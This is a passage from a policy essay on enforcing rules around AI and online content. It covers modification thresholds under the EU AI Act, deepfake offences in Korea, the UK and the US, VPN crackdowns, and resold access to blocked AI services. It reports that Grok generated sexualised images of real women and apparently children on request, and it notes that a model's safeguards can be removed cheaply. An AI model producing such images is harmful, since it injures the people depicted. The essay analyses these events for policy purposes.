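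The Act has no specific rule for products already built on a model that the Commission later orders off the market, so a cautious company would make sure it can replace the model. Companies also face the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, people injured by a defective product will be able to sue its manufacturer even if the fault lies in a model the manufacturer downloaded for free.

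#### If the firm modifies the model

Hacker and Holweg place modifications to an AI model on a scale from writing better prompts, through connecting the model to company documents, to fine-tuning and distillation. Under the Commission's guidelines, whether someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one depends on how much computing power the modification uses. The indicative threshold is one third of what the original developer used for training.

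Few businesses will come anywhere near it. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is 6 × parameters × tokens. For a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens:

- original training: 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations
- threshold: one third of that, or 9 × 10²³
- fine-tuning on 100 million tokens of company documents: 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 1.8 × 10¹⁹

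The Lyon company would have to do 50,000 times as much fine-tuning to reach the threshold. Even then, its duties as a provider would cover only its modification.

The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the computing power used to modify a model rather than the danger of the modification. Removing a model's safeguards can cost a few thousand dollars, as the example of Zhipu's model showed. Hacker and Holweg propose combining a computing threshold with an assessment of whether the modification creates or increases a risk. This would catch cheap but dangerous changes, but it would also create more uncertainty for honest firms. They also recommend keeping a copy of the unmodified model so that testers can tell whether a harmful answer comes from the original or from the changes.

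A separate rule in Article 25 applies even if the business makes no technical changes to the system. If a manager starts using a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, the new purpose makes the system high-risk, and the employer takes on the provider's duties for it. Many employers will probably trigger this rule without noticing. The change is also hard for an authority to detect, since the software looks the same as before.

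### Why businesses should be easier to reach than individuals

An authority can write to a company at its registered address, demand its contracts and question its staff, and a large company that breaks the rules also risks losing customers and recruits. Enforcing rules against companies intrudes less on privacy than enforcing them against individuals, but a bias audit still needs data on applicants' race and sex, and the logs that the EU requires may contain personal information.

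New York made little use of these advantages. Lawmakers let employers decide in private whether the law applied to them, and relied on job applicants to notice when employers decided wrongly.

An employer that stayed silent therefore ran almost no risk. If an audit and the resulting legal exposure cost $20,000 a year, even the maximum fine of $547,500 deters an employer only if the chance of paying it exceeds about 3.7%. With two complaints in two years, the chance was probably far lower.

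The city could make violations easier to detect by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a yearly statement of whether it uses software to score or rank applicants, and how much weight the results carry. Failing to file would be a violation that a clerk could spot, and the employer's contract with the software company would contradict a false statement. The department would still need people who can read a bias audit, since it missed most of the problems that the Comptroller found in documents already online.

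The EU has avoided some of these weaknesses. Its deployers must keep logs, and employers must tell workers about a high-risk system before using it on them, which gives unions and staff a chance to report violations. But a provider can decide that a system in a listed field, such as hiring, is not high-risk because it performs only a minor task. The provider must document that decision, and the exception is unavailable if the system profiles people, so European companies have less discretion than New York's employers. Authorities will still have to request and understand the documents. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that governments are struggling to pay for the technical expertise this kind of supervision requires.

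## Criminal offences for sexual deepfakes and the tools that make them

Regulators can't survey every computer owner each year, so rules for individuals depend mostly on the police. Such rules already exist for sexual deepfakes made with AI. South Korea punishes people even for watching them, the United Kingdom for making them, and the United States for publishing them. The UK has also passed a ban on possessing certain AI models, which goes further than Hawley's import ban.

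### South Korea's offence of watching a deepfake

In August 2024 South Koreans learned of Telegram chat rooms whose members shared sexual deepfakes of people they knew. ABC News reported that unconfirmed lists of schools with victims spread online and that many girls and women took their photographs off social media. The police began a seven-month crackdown on 28 August.

South Korea's parliament changed the law within weeks. Until then, making a sexual deepfake was a crime only if prosecutors could show that the maker meant to distribute it. Since 16 October 2024, making one has been a crime whatever the purpose, with a maximum sentence of seven years. Anyone who possesses, buys, stores or watches one faces up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. A draft of the law punished only those who did so "knowingly". Legislators removed that word because they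 expected defendants to claim ignorance, although Korean criminal law still generally requires intent.

Viewers are much harder to find than makers. The victim of a circulating deepfake may recognise her own face and guess which acquaintance had the photograph. Someone who only watches leaves traces on a phone and in the records of a messaging service, often a foreign one. Korean police sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026). Telegram first gave them data on suspects in the autumn of 2024, so catching a viewer depends heavily on whether a foreign company chooses to cooperate. These requests also intrude on privacy, because chat room records can expose members who never opened an illegal video.

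Even people who make sexual deepfakes can go undetected for a long time. In *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*, Jung (2026) describes a Seoul police officer arrested on 16 September 2026 after an undercover investigation of a Telegram room. He had allegedly made more than 400 explicit deepfakes of acquaintances over more than two years while serving as an officer. Investigators say they found about 5,600 illicit images and videos in his possession, about 2,600 of them deepfakes.

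### What the Korean police figures show

Arrests for sexual deepfakes rose steeply in South Korea. Police recorded 180 cases in 2023 and 297 in the first seven months of 2024, when they booked 178 suspects (OPB, *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes*, 2024). Seol's *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes* reports 267 arrests from January to August 2024. During the crackdown from 28 August 2024 to 31 March 2025, police caught 963 suspects and detained 59 of them (Asia Business Daily, *Police Arrest 963 for Deepfake Sexual Crimes*).

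Teenagers made up 65% of suspects in deepfake sexual crimes in 2021 and 74% in early 2024. The share reached 81% for January to November 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers*. Among the 963 people caught in the crackdown, it was 69%. These figures may reflect who gets caught as much as who offends. A boy who shares a fake picture of a classmate at school is easier to identify than an adult who trades pictures of strangers anonymously.

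The figures available for comparing clearance rates (the share of reported cases in which police catch a suspect) cover all online sexual violence, including secretly filmed videos. Financial News (2025) compares the year to October 2025 with the year before. The new offences took effect two weeks before the later period began.

| All online sexual violence | Nov 2023 to Oct 2024 | Nov 2024 to Oct 2025 |
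|---|---|---|
| Reported cases | about 3,270 | 4,413 |
| Cleared cases | 2,273 | 3,411 |
| Clearance rate | 69.5% | 77.3% |
| Suspects caught | 2,406 | 3,557 |
| Uncleared cases | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

Of the cases reported in the later year, 1,553 involved deepfakes, and about half the suspects were teenagers. The police clearly did more work and did it better. They cleared about 1,140 more cases than the year before, almost exactly the increase in reports.

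The figures say much less about deterrence. Leaving aside cases that the police discover themselves, the chance that an offender gets caught is

chance of getting caught = share of offences reported × clearance rate

Suppose victims report 10% of offences. The improvement in the clearance rate would then raise the chance that an offence is cleared from 0.10 × 69.5% = 7.0% to 0.10 × 77.3% = 7.7%, which an offender would hardly notice. If the share reported also rose to 15%, the chance would be 11.6%. Nobody knows the true share, because many victims never learn that a deepfake of them exists.

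Police received an average of 1.85 deepfake reports a day before the crackdown and 6.98 a day afterwards. The average was 17.57 at one point, according to Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year*, and police credited their arrests for the slowdown that followed. The arrests may well have deterred some people, but the rise had come during a national panic, when parents and schools were looking for deepfakes, and reports would probably have fallen anyway as the panic faded.

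The new law also increased the number of possible suspects, because only watching deepfakes had not been an offence before. The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025) reports that the police extended their crackdown to October 2026 and included consumers of illegal content. In the first six months of this second campaign, police made 1,506 arrests for making, spreading, buying, possessing or viewing illegal sexual material of all kinds, according to Jang's *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대* (2026).

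Deepfake arrests have since fallen. ThreatCluster's *South Korea Arrests 419 Suspects in Major Deepfake Crime Crackdown* reports 419 arrests in the first seven months of 2026, less than half the number in the seven-month crackdown. But The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) reports that more than 17,000 deepfake sex videos had reached the media regulator for review by August, already more than in all of 2025. One person can make hundreds of videos, and several people can report the same one, so the number of offenders may not have grown. Still, the figure suggests that the arrests did not solve the problem.

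Children under 14 are exempt from criminal punishment in South Korea, though a family court can order supervision or education. Of the 963 people caught in the crackdown, 72 were that young. A police visit soon after the first picture would probably do more to stop these children than a longer maximum sentence.

### Creating an intimate image in the UK

Sharing a sexual deepfake without consent was already a crime in England and Wales, but making one of an adult and keeping it was not. Parliament passed two new offences in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, one for creating such an image and one for asking somebody else to create it. Ministers waited more than seven months to bring them into force, on 6 February 2026, through the Ministry of Justice's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026). The law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026)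 attributes their commencement to the controversy over Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI.

The prosecutor must show that the defendant created the image intentionally, that the person in it did not consent, and that the defendant did not reasonably believe they had consented. Creating the image can be an offence even if nobody else saw it. The maximum sentence in the 2025 Act is six months in prison.

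The offence is therefore difficult to detect. If a man makes a fake nude of a colleague on his own laptop and shows it to nobody, she won't know to report it. Police may find the picture if they search the laptop for another reason, or a partner may come across it. The chance of detection must be very low for most private creation, but the offence gives victims who find out a clear basis for a complaint.

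### Possessing a model made to produce child abuse images

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime in England and Wales to possess a "child sexual abuse image-generator", even if the owner has never produced a picture with it. The Act defines a generator as a thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of," child sexual abuse images. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the definition can cover a full model, a small file that modifies one, or a website. Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a generator is also an offence. The maximum sentence is five years.

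Making, possessing and distributing child sexual abuse images was already illegal, including those that AI produced, but there was a gap in the law on the models used to make them. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet explains that offenders take ordinary image models, train them further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that searches for abuse images, found an anonymous web page linking to models that could reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims.

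The words "made or adapted" separate these models from ordinary ones. Downloading a version of Stable Diffusion trained on abuse images is an offence, but downloading the ordinary version to draw landscapes is not, even though a determined person could misuse the same file. Some models fall between these cases because hobbyists have tuned them for adult pornography but they will also generate sexual images of children if prompted. To convict the owner of such a model, a prosecutor would need evidence of what it was adapted for, such as the training images, the file's name or the seller's advertisement. The Home Office says that the offence will not criminalise AI developers.

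The Act provides several defences:

- The defendant did not know, and had no cause to suspect, that the thing was a generator.
- Somebody sent it without being asked, and the defendant did not keep it for an unreasonable time.
- The defendant was preventing, detecting or investigating crime, or acting for criminal proceedings.
- The defendant was working for the intelligence services, or for the communications regulator Ofcom on online safety.

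The defendant has to prove the defence, so a person who downloads a large archive of models and later learns that one is illegal would have to show that the defence applies. Internet companies are not liable for what customers store with them if they did not know about it and remove it promptly once they find out. Another part of the Act lets ministers authorise organisations to hold generators for testing. Without authorisation, a laboratory checking whether a model can produce abuse images might break the law.

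This offence was not yet in force on 25 August 2026, when the government's website still marked the section as "prospective". Police therefore had no record of enforcing it by then.

Once the offence takes effect, investigators will probably find most generators while investigating something else, such as the sale of images. The Act that creates the offence also lets border officers make a traveller unlock a phone if they reasonably suspect that it holds abuse material. However, their scan looks only for known images and would miss a newly trained model. People who sell generators are easier to find than people who only keep them, because sellers have to advertise and take payment.

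According to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026), the Internet Watch Foundation found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Better searching by the charity could explain part of the increase. Still, the threat of prison for making or possessing these images has not stopped people from making them.

The offence is a narrow precedent for banning other models. It barely affects lawful users, because nobody has a legitimate personal use for a model trained to depict child abuse. But banning possession of Qwen would take a useful tool from many people who had done no harm with it.

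British law is already more lenient towards "nudification" tools, which produce fake nudes of real people. Since 29 June 2026, another section of the Act has made it a crime to make or supply one, with a maximum sentence of three years. The offence applies if a reasonable person would consider that the defendant made or supplied the tool to produce such images. A supplier has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making images without consent. Possessing a nudification tool is not a crime, but using it on someone who has not agreed is.

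### US law on publishing, removal and compensation

American federal law starts later, at publication. U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery", an intimate image of an identifiable person that a reasonable viewer could not distinguish from a real one. If the person is an adult, the prosecutor must also show that:

- the person did not consent to publication;
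- the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting;
- the image is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher intended harm, or the publication caused it.

The maximum sentence is two years. If the person depicted is a minor, the prosecutor must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to sexually arouse someone, and the maximum is three years. Threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months if it shows an adult and 30 months if it shows a minor. A court must also order the offender to compensate the victim and forfeit property used in the crime, which could include the computer.

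The American offence does not cover someone who makes a deepfake of an adult but never publishes or threatens to publish it. This makes it easier to enforce than the British offence, because publication creates evidence, alerts the victim to the crime, and can often be traced to an account.

The Act's second main part requires platforms, meaning websites and apps that mainly host users' content, to remove an image within 48 hours of a victim's written request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the criminal provisions took effect when the president signed the law on 19 May 2025, while platforms had a year to prepare. Latham & Watkins, in *President Trump Signs “Take It Down Act” Into Law* (2025), reads the criminal liability as aimed at the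 people who post images, not at the platforms.

The removal duty may matter more to a victim than the criminal offence, because a platform can delete a picture without knowing who posted it, while a prosecutor must identify the offender. But the duty to remove "identical" copies does not cover slightly altered ones, and an offshore site may ignore the request.

The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue the people who make or distribute sexual deepfakes of them, without waiting for a prosecutor or having to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt. The Senate bill sets damages at $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake is connected with a sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in January 2026, according to LeoDex's *TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law*, but the House must also pass it before anyone can sue under it. Victims would still have to identify the defendant,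 and a defendant who is a 15-year-old classmate is unlikely to be able to pay the damages.

### Grok and the pressure on its provider

In late December 2025 the social network X, which belonged to xAI, made it easy to edit other people's photographs with Grok. Users replied to women's pictures by asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate included images of people in swimwear, so not all of the 3 million were illegal.

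The company first put the responsibility on its users. On 3 January 2026 Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content "will suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X's safety account repeated the warning and said that X removes such material, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police where necessary. But in the UK, the offence of creating an intimate image of an adult was not yet in force, and it can't apply to images made before 6 February. A prosecutor could have used the older offence of sharing such an image, but would have had to argue that the user had shared a picture that Grok's own account posted.

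Regulators instead directed their demands at the company. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting people in the UK, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. On 26 January, it opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began an investigation on 14 January. Two days later, he ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing the illegal images and to report within five days on the steps it had taken.

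X changed Grok's image tool while most of this was still under way. On 9 January it limited the tool on the network to paying subscribers, although people could still use the separate Grok app. X later argued that payment would help hold abusers accountable, presumably because a subscriber is easier to identify. The British prime minister's office called the change insulting to victims because it turned the tool into a paid service. On 14 January X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to block such pictures where they are illegal.

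The main change came nine days after Ofcom's first message, but it was incomplete. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok would still sexualise photographs, even when they told it that the person had not consented. The flood of public pictures on X had largely stopped, however, without any criminal convictions.

Prosecutors could not have worked nearly that fast. If one in ten of the estimated 3 million images was illegal, and each offender made ten illegal images, there would be 30,000 offenders. South Korean police caught 3,557 suspects for all online sexual violence in a year of intensive work, so at their pace the cases would take more than eight years. In each case, investigators would first have to get the account holder's details from X, find the person behind the account and examine their devices.

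The company could also block pictures that the criminal law doesn't cover. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers nudity and sexual acts, so publishing a fake picture of a woman in a bikini is generally not a crime under it, even if she finds it humiliating. But a block would also stop harmless edits, such as a clothes shop adding a swimsuit to a photo of a consenting model.

Several governments have since made providers legally responsible. The UK's new Act requires chatbots such as Grok to protect users from illegal content, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026). The EU's new ban requires providers to have safeguards, which can include safe prompt design or abuse detection, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026).

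X stood to lose its European offices, its advertisers and its place in the app stores. Some of the people Grok now refuses will presumably switch to downloaded image models, and the police can pursue them only under the offences that apply to users.

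## VPN restrictions and access to blocked online services

When a provider or a government blocks an online service in a country, people there can often still reach it through a virtual private network (VPN). A VPN sends a user's internet traffic through an encrypted connection to a server, often in another country. The user's internet provider can see only the connection to that server, and websites receive the server's IP address instead of the user's.

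Governments that restrict websites have to decide what to do about VPNs. China licenses VPNs and occasionally punishes users, Russia fines people for what they look up, and the United Kingdom regulates the websites, not VPN users.

### China's licences and its 2026 campaign

Chinese rules from the 1990s require international internet traffic to pass through gateways run by state telecoms companies. In 2017 the industry ministry also barred anyone from offering cross-border VPNs without its approval. A multinational can rent an approved line to its head office, but an ordinary person has no comparable option. Police can warn users or fine them up to 15,000 yuan, about $2,100, but they have mostly pursued sellers. In 2017 a court in Guangxi sentenced one seller, Wu Xiangyang, to five and a half years in prison. In 2018 police in Guangdong fined a man 1,000 yuan for using a circumvention app.

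Cases against users have been rare and hard to predict. The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government, reports in *4年前翻牆也被罰 中共被指無法律依據* (2026) that police in Fujian punished a man in July 2024 for visiting foreign websites through a VPN in 2020.

Pressure on users has grown since September 2026. China Digital Times' *【CDT周报】第292期* (2026) describes a campaign that began in universities and spread to hospitals and government offices. More than 30 institutions published warnings that treat VPNs, gaming accelerators and even roaming on a foreign SIM card as illegal. Students had to check their own devices, sign pledges and in some cases report classmates. A university teacher in Xinjiang was detained by police and then lost their job for browsing foreign sites and reposting content from them. A medical student in Guangxi received 12 months' probation and a permanent note in their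 file.

The team behind a dissident's X account searched the procurement notices of 2,952 universities and found that 228, about one in 13, had bought or renewed systems for detecting VPN use within a year. One college wanted a system that recognises at least 70 circumvention tools and keeps risk profiles of users for six months. Another asked for a list of offending students that showed their time on foreign social media to the second.

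A university is much better placed than the police to enforce these restrictions against users. Students log in to its network under their own names, so violations on campus are much more likely to be detected, unless a student uses a phone's mobile data. The university can also discipline students without going to court.

Enforcement can also affect people who don't use a VPN. A student in Zhejiang who had no VPN used the campus network to visit the websites of an English exam and of the Australian and New Zealand immigration services. The university called the student in for visiting "sensitive" foreign sites.

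People who write the software face far harsher treatment. China Digital Times reports that a contributor to Hysteria, an open-source circumvention tool, received three and a half years in prison in October 2026. The project has contributors in many countries, but this one lived in China.

### Russia's fines for searching

Russia first targeted VPN companies, with a law that took effect in November 2017 and required them to block the sites on the state's banned list, according to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026). The law exempted the authorities and companies with a technical need for unrestricted access.

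In July 2025 Russia adopted two rules that apply to users. Since 1 September 2025, Article 13.53 of the administrative code has set a fine of 3,000 to 5,000 roubles (about $40 to $65) for deliberately searching for or opening material that users know is on the federal list of extremist materials. The list had more than 5,400 entries in July 2025, and *Expansion of anti-extremism and anti-terrorism legislation*, from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), notes that it was unclear how the authorities would establish intent. The other rule makes VPN use an aggravating circumstance in certain crimes. People may otherwise use VPNs "for any legal purposes", according to a post by the lawmaker Anton Gorelkin quoted in Global Voices' *Users in Russia could be punished for searching the internet* (2025).

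Accounts differ on whom a related provision, Article 13.52, penalises. Mediazona's *Searched and about to be fined* (2025) presents it as a ban on using VPNs to get round blocks, with fines of up to 200,000 roubles for individuals. Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves bill on fines for online search* (2025) describes liability for the owners of VPN services. Interfax is probably right, because Kolomychenko's *Kremlin Struggles to Solve a VPN Problem of Its Own Making* (2026) reported that officials were still considering fines for VPN users ten months after the rules took effect.

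#### Seven known cases

Sergei Glukhikh, a 20-year-old from the Urals, was the first person charged under the search ban. His lawyer told reporters that Glukhikh had come across information about two Ukrainian military units while on public transport, and that his internet provider reported this to the FSB, the security service, on its own initiative. In December 2025 a court fined him less than $40, according to The Moscow Times' *First Russian Fined for Googling ‘Extremist’ Content* (2025).

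Few cases have followed. *Anti-Extremist Law Enforcement in June 2026* (2026), by SOVA Center, a Moscow research group that tracks such prosecutions, lists the fourth and fifth that it knew of. *Ищете запрещенную музыку через VPN?* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in August police in Kurgan brought a case against a 19-year-old who had found a banned song and played it through a circumvention tool. The police did not explain how they had detected the search, according to Monitor's *Rusa zaradi poslušanja pesmi prek VPN-ja doletela kazen* (2026). Lenta.ru's *В Подмосковье назначили первый штраф за поиск запрещенной информации в сети* (2026) reports the first known fine in the Moscow region, in November, and an earlier fine for a 16-year-old in Siberia, which his or her parents have to pay. That makes at least seven known cases in just over 14 months.

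VPN use in Russia is widespread. The polling group ExtremeScan found that the share of Russian internet users with a VPN rose from 27% in September 2025 to 36% in March 2026. In a poll by the opposition's Anti-Corruption Foundation, 13% of respondents used one regularly and 27% occasionally. The Warsaw research institute OSW puts the share at 40% or more. Downloads rose even faster. Russian users downloaded VPN apps from Google's app store 9.2 million times in March 2026, 14 times as many as a year earlier, according to Meduza's *Kommersant reports Russian users downloaded VPN apps 9.2 million times in March* (2026). But downloads exaggerate the number of users because many people install several VPNs as backups, according to The Moscow Times (2026).

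The search ban punishes only people who look for listed material, and nobody knows how many do. Suppose that 40 million Russians use VPNs and that 1% of them, or 400,000, deliberately opened something on the list during those 14 months. Seven cases would put p at about 1 in 57,000, and the expected fine at

5,000 roubles × 7 / 400,000 = 0.09 roubles

Even if the police had brought a hundred cases for every one that became public, the expected fine would be about 9 roubles, less than the price of a bus ticket. An expected fine this small can deter only people who greatly overestimate the risk. Some people seem to have become curious instead, as the news outlet DOSH reports that searches for banned material rose sharply after the fines began.

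The fines probably didn't cause the growth in VPN use either. Kolomychenko attributes that growth to the blocking of services people already liked, first Instagram, Facebook and YouTube, then Telegram, which the authorities began to slow down in early 2026. Instagram and YouTube are still among the most popular sites in Russia.

#### VPN use as an aggravating circumstance

The authorities can enforce the second rule without monitoring searches, because it applies to people whom the police have already caught for something else. In December 2025, a court in the Tula region sentenced a man to one year and eight months for buying drugs, in one of the first two such cases that journalists found. Meduza's *Russian courts begin treating VPN use as aggravating circumstance in drug cases* (2026) reports that the court treated his use of a VPN to find the drugs online as an aggravating circumstance.

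In July 2026 the head of Russia's Investigative Committee, Alexander Bastrykin, proposed making the use of VPNs, proxies and neural networks an aggravating circumstance throughout the criminal code, according to NeMoskva (2026). Under such a rule, a fraudster who wrote letters with a chatbot might get a longer sentence than one who wrote the same letters without one. CNews' *Наличие VPN стало доводом для отправки в СИЗО* (2026) reports that investigators have begun to cite VPNs or self-deleting messages as a reason to jail suspects before trial. If two in five Russians have a VPN, having one is a very weak sign that a suspect will flee or destroy evidence.

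#### Back to filters, prices and hosts

Most of Russia's newer plans would restrict VPNs without having to catch individuals. Meduza describes a budget of 60 billion roubles over three years for filtering traffic, and a proposal to charge VPN users much more for mobile internet. The Moscow Times' *В России начнут наказывать владельцев серверов за размещение VPN* (2026) reports a plan to bar hosting companies for a year from renting servers to VPN owners on an official register. Hosts would also have to identify their customers and ask what the servers are for.

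Ten VPN services reported tighter blocking in the week after Russia's parliamentary elections in September 2026, according to Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026). Filters can recognise older VPN protocols, but Kolomychenko explains that newer ones, such as VLESS, disguise the traffic as an ordinary secure connection to a website. Developers usually release an update soon after each new block. Kolomychenko expects a war of attrition with no clear winner.

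### Age checks in the United Kingdom

Since 25 July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required websites that show pornography to check visitors' ages reliably, for example with an identity document or a facial scan. The regulator Ofcom enforces the rule, and in December 2025 it fined AVS Group, which runs pornography sites, £1 million. The Act does not make it an offence for an adult or a child to use a VPN to avoid a check.

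The Swiss company Proton reported that hourly sign-ups for its VPN rose by more than 1,400% when the UK's age checks took effect. That percentage is hard to interpret without the starting number. Ofcom's *Online Nation* report (2025) estimated that daily users of VPN apps in the UK rose from about 650,000 before the checks to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 in November.

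Ofcom has estimated that about 14 million people in the UK watch pornography online. The increase in daily VPN users at the August peak, roughly 750,000, equals about 5% of them. A daily count misses people who use a VPN only occasionally, so the true share avoiding the checks this way may have been higher, but most viewers evidently did something else. Some proved their age, some gave up, and others presumably went to sites that did not comply with the law. Moving to those sites is more worrying than using a VPN, since a site without the required age checks may also break the rules on illegal material.

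In January 2026 the House of Lords voted to stop companies from supplying VPNs to children, and in March the government began consulting on limits to children's VPN use. Both proposals would make VPN companies responsible for applying the restrictions. To turn away children, a VPN company would have to check the age of every customer, including adults who bought the VPN to avoid identifying themselves.

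### Free access for students in Beijing

An experiment in China suggests that blocking can work, despite the evidence from Russia. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing and followed them for 18 months. They gave randomly chosen students a free subscription to a tool that bypassed China's internet blocks, and left others without one as a comparison.

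Nearly half of the students with a free subscription never used it. Those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites.

Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news for four months, using newsletters and small payments for quizzes whose answers appeared in outlets such as the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. These students started to read foreign news and kept reading after the payments stopped. They learned about events that the censors had suppressed, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about China's economy. They also became willing to pay for access themselves. A little of what they learned reached their roommates.

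The deterrence formula needs one more term to describe this. Write c for the cost of getting round a block, in money, time and trouble. A person who thinks only about costs and benefits evades the block when

b > c + p × F

For most VPN users the expected penalty, p × F, is close to zero, so the decision depends on the benefit of access, b, and the expense and inconvenience of getting it, c. Chen and Yang reduced c to almost nothing, but use of foreign news hardly rose because most students saw little benefit in it. The encouragement raised b. A few dollars a month and a slow connection are enough to deter people who barely want access, so the state does not have to punish anybody.

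In Russia, blocking Instagram gave millions of people a strong reason to learn how VPNs work, and installing one became easier once friends and relatives could help. Russians were also losing something they used every day, whereas the students in Beijing were being offered something new.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

The closest parallel in AI is Italy's block on ChatGPT. On 31 March 2023 the Italian privacy regulator announced an order against OpenAI, citing unlawful collection of personal data and the lack of an age check. OpenAI then blocked users in Italy. It restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy notices, a way to object to personal data being used for training, and a question about the user's age. Nobody in Italy risked a penalty for using ChatGPT through a VPN.

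*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) measured how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected programmers. It compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. Italian users' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered. Data on Google searches and the use of Tor, a free network that hides users' locations, showed a significant increase in attempts to get around the block.

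The two results are consistent, but the data on searches and Tor are national totals, so they don't show that the same programmers were getting back into ChatGPT. Some may have returned to their old ways of working or switched to another assistant, such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which Italy had not blocked.

The often-repeated 50% figure is also less certain than it seems. In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. They found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. It is safer to conclude that the block disrupted work briefly and that users adapted within days.

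Italy's restriction did, however, lead OpenAI to change its service within a month, because the company wanted its Italian customers back. A developer that earns nothing in the country would not have had that motive.

### Resold access to AI

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China or Russia, and the companies themselves try to keep out users there. Honglin Bao, Mengyi Sun and Misha Teplitskiy tested how well such restrictions work by training a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's style in the abstracts of scientific papers. They estimated that about 12.6% of preprints showed signs of it by August 2023, and that use was 7.7% higher in countries without legal access than elsewhere. This leaves little doubt that many researchers got around the restrictions. Scientists who write in a second language have more to gain from ChatGPT's help, which may explain the higher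 use in those countries.

A VPN alone is often not enough to use a blocked AI service, because the provider may also ask for a foreign phone number or bank card. Resellers get around this by opening accounts in permitted countries, connecting them to their own server and selling access to customers who pay in local currency. These customers may not need a VPN, since they can reach the service through the reseller's server.

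In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models. The developers had bought access through commercial proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. Although Anthropic could see every request, it established what was happening only after millions of exchanges.

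Customers of resellers also take risks. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 "shadow" services that claim to offer leading models without regional limits, and found that 187 academic papers had used them. Almost half of the model identity checks failed in tests of three of these services. A customer may therefore pay for one model and get a cheaper one with different safeguards. The reseller can also read and keep every prompt.

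A ban on a foreign AI service would push some of its users towards unsupervised resellers. If the United States banned DeepSeek's own chatbot, a person who only wanted cheap answers would probably switch to a legal competitor, but someone who insisted on DeepSeek could buy access from a reseller.

### Who gets punished

When tens of millions of people do something and the police act against a handful, the police in effect decide who the law applies to. Some of the Russian cases, such as Glukhikh's, seem to have come about by chance, but prosecutors can also use a rule that almost everybody breaks against a critic they cannot convict of anything else. VPN use can serve the same purpose when it is treated as a reason for pre-trial detention.

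Penalties vary as much as the choice of targets. One man in China was fined 1,000 yuan for using the foreign internet without permission, while a teacher in Xinjiang lost their career for it. Legal access also depends on who the user is. A company in Shanghai can rent an authorized line and Russian officials are exempt from the blocks, but a student who needs a foreign journal article has no legal way to get it. One Chinese university faculty told its students that even academic need did not excuse unauthorized access.

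Everyone on a monitored network loses privacy, even though few people are fined. A university can't find the students who use VPNs without also examining the traffic of those who don't. The Kurgan case may make any Russian wonder whether a VPN hides anything, and that uncertainty can deter people from reading legal material.

A fairer rule would name the conduct precisely, set a time limit for old cases and require the authority to publish the number of people it penalises. The authority would also need to be able to apply the rule to most violators it might find, which rules out conduct as common as VPN use in Russia.

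### What carries over to AI safety

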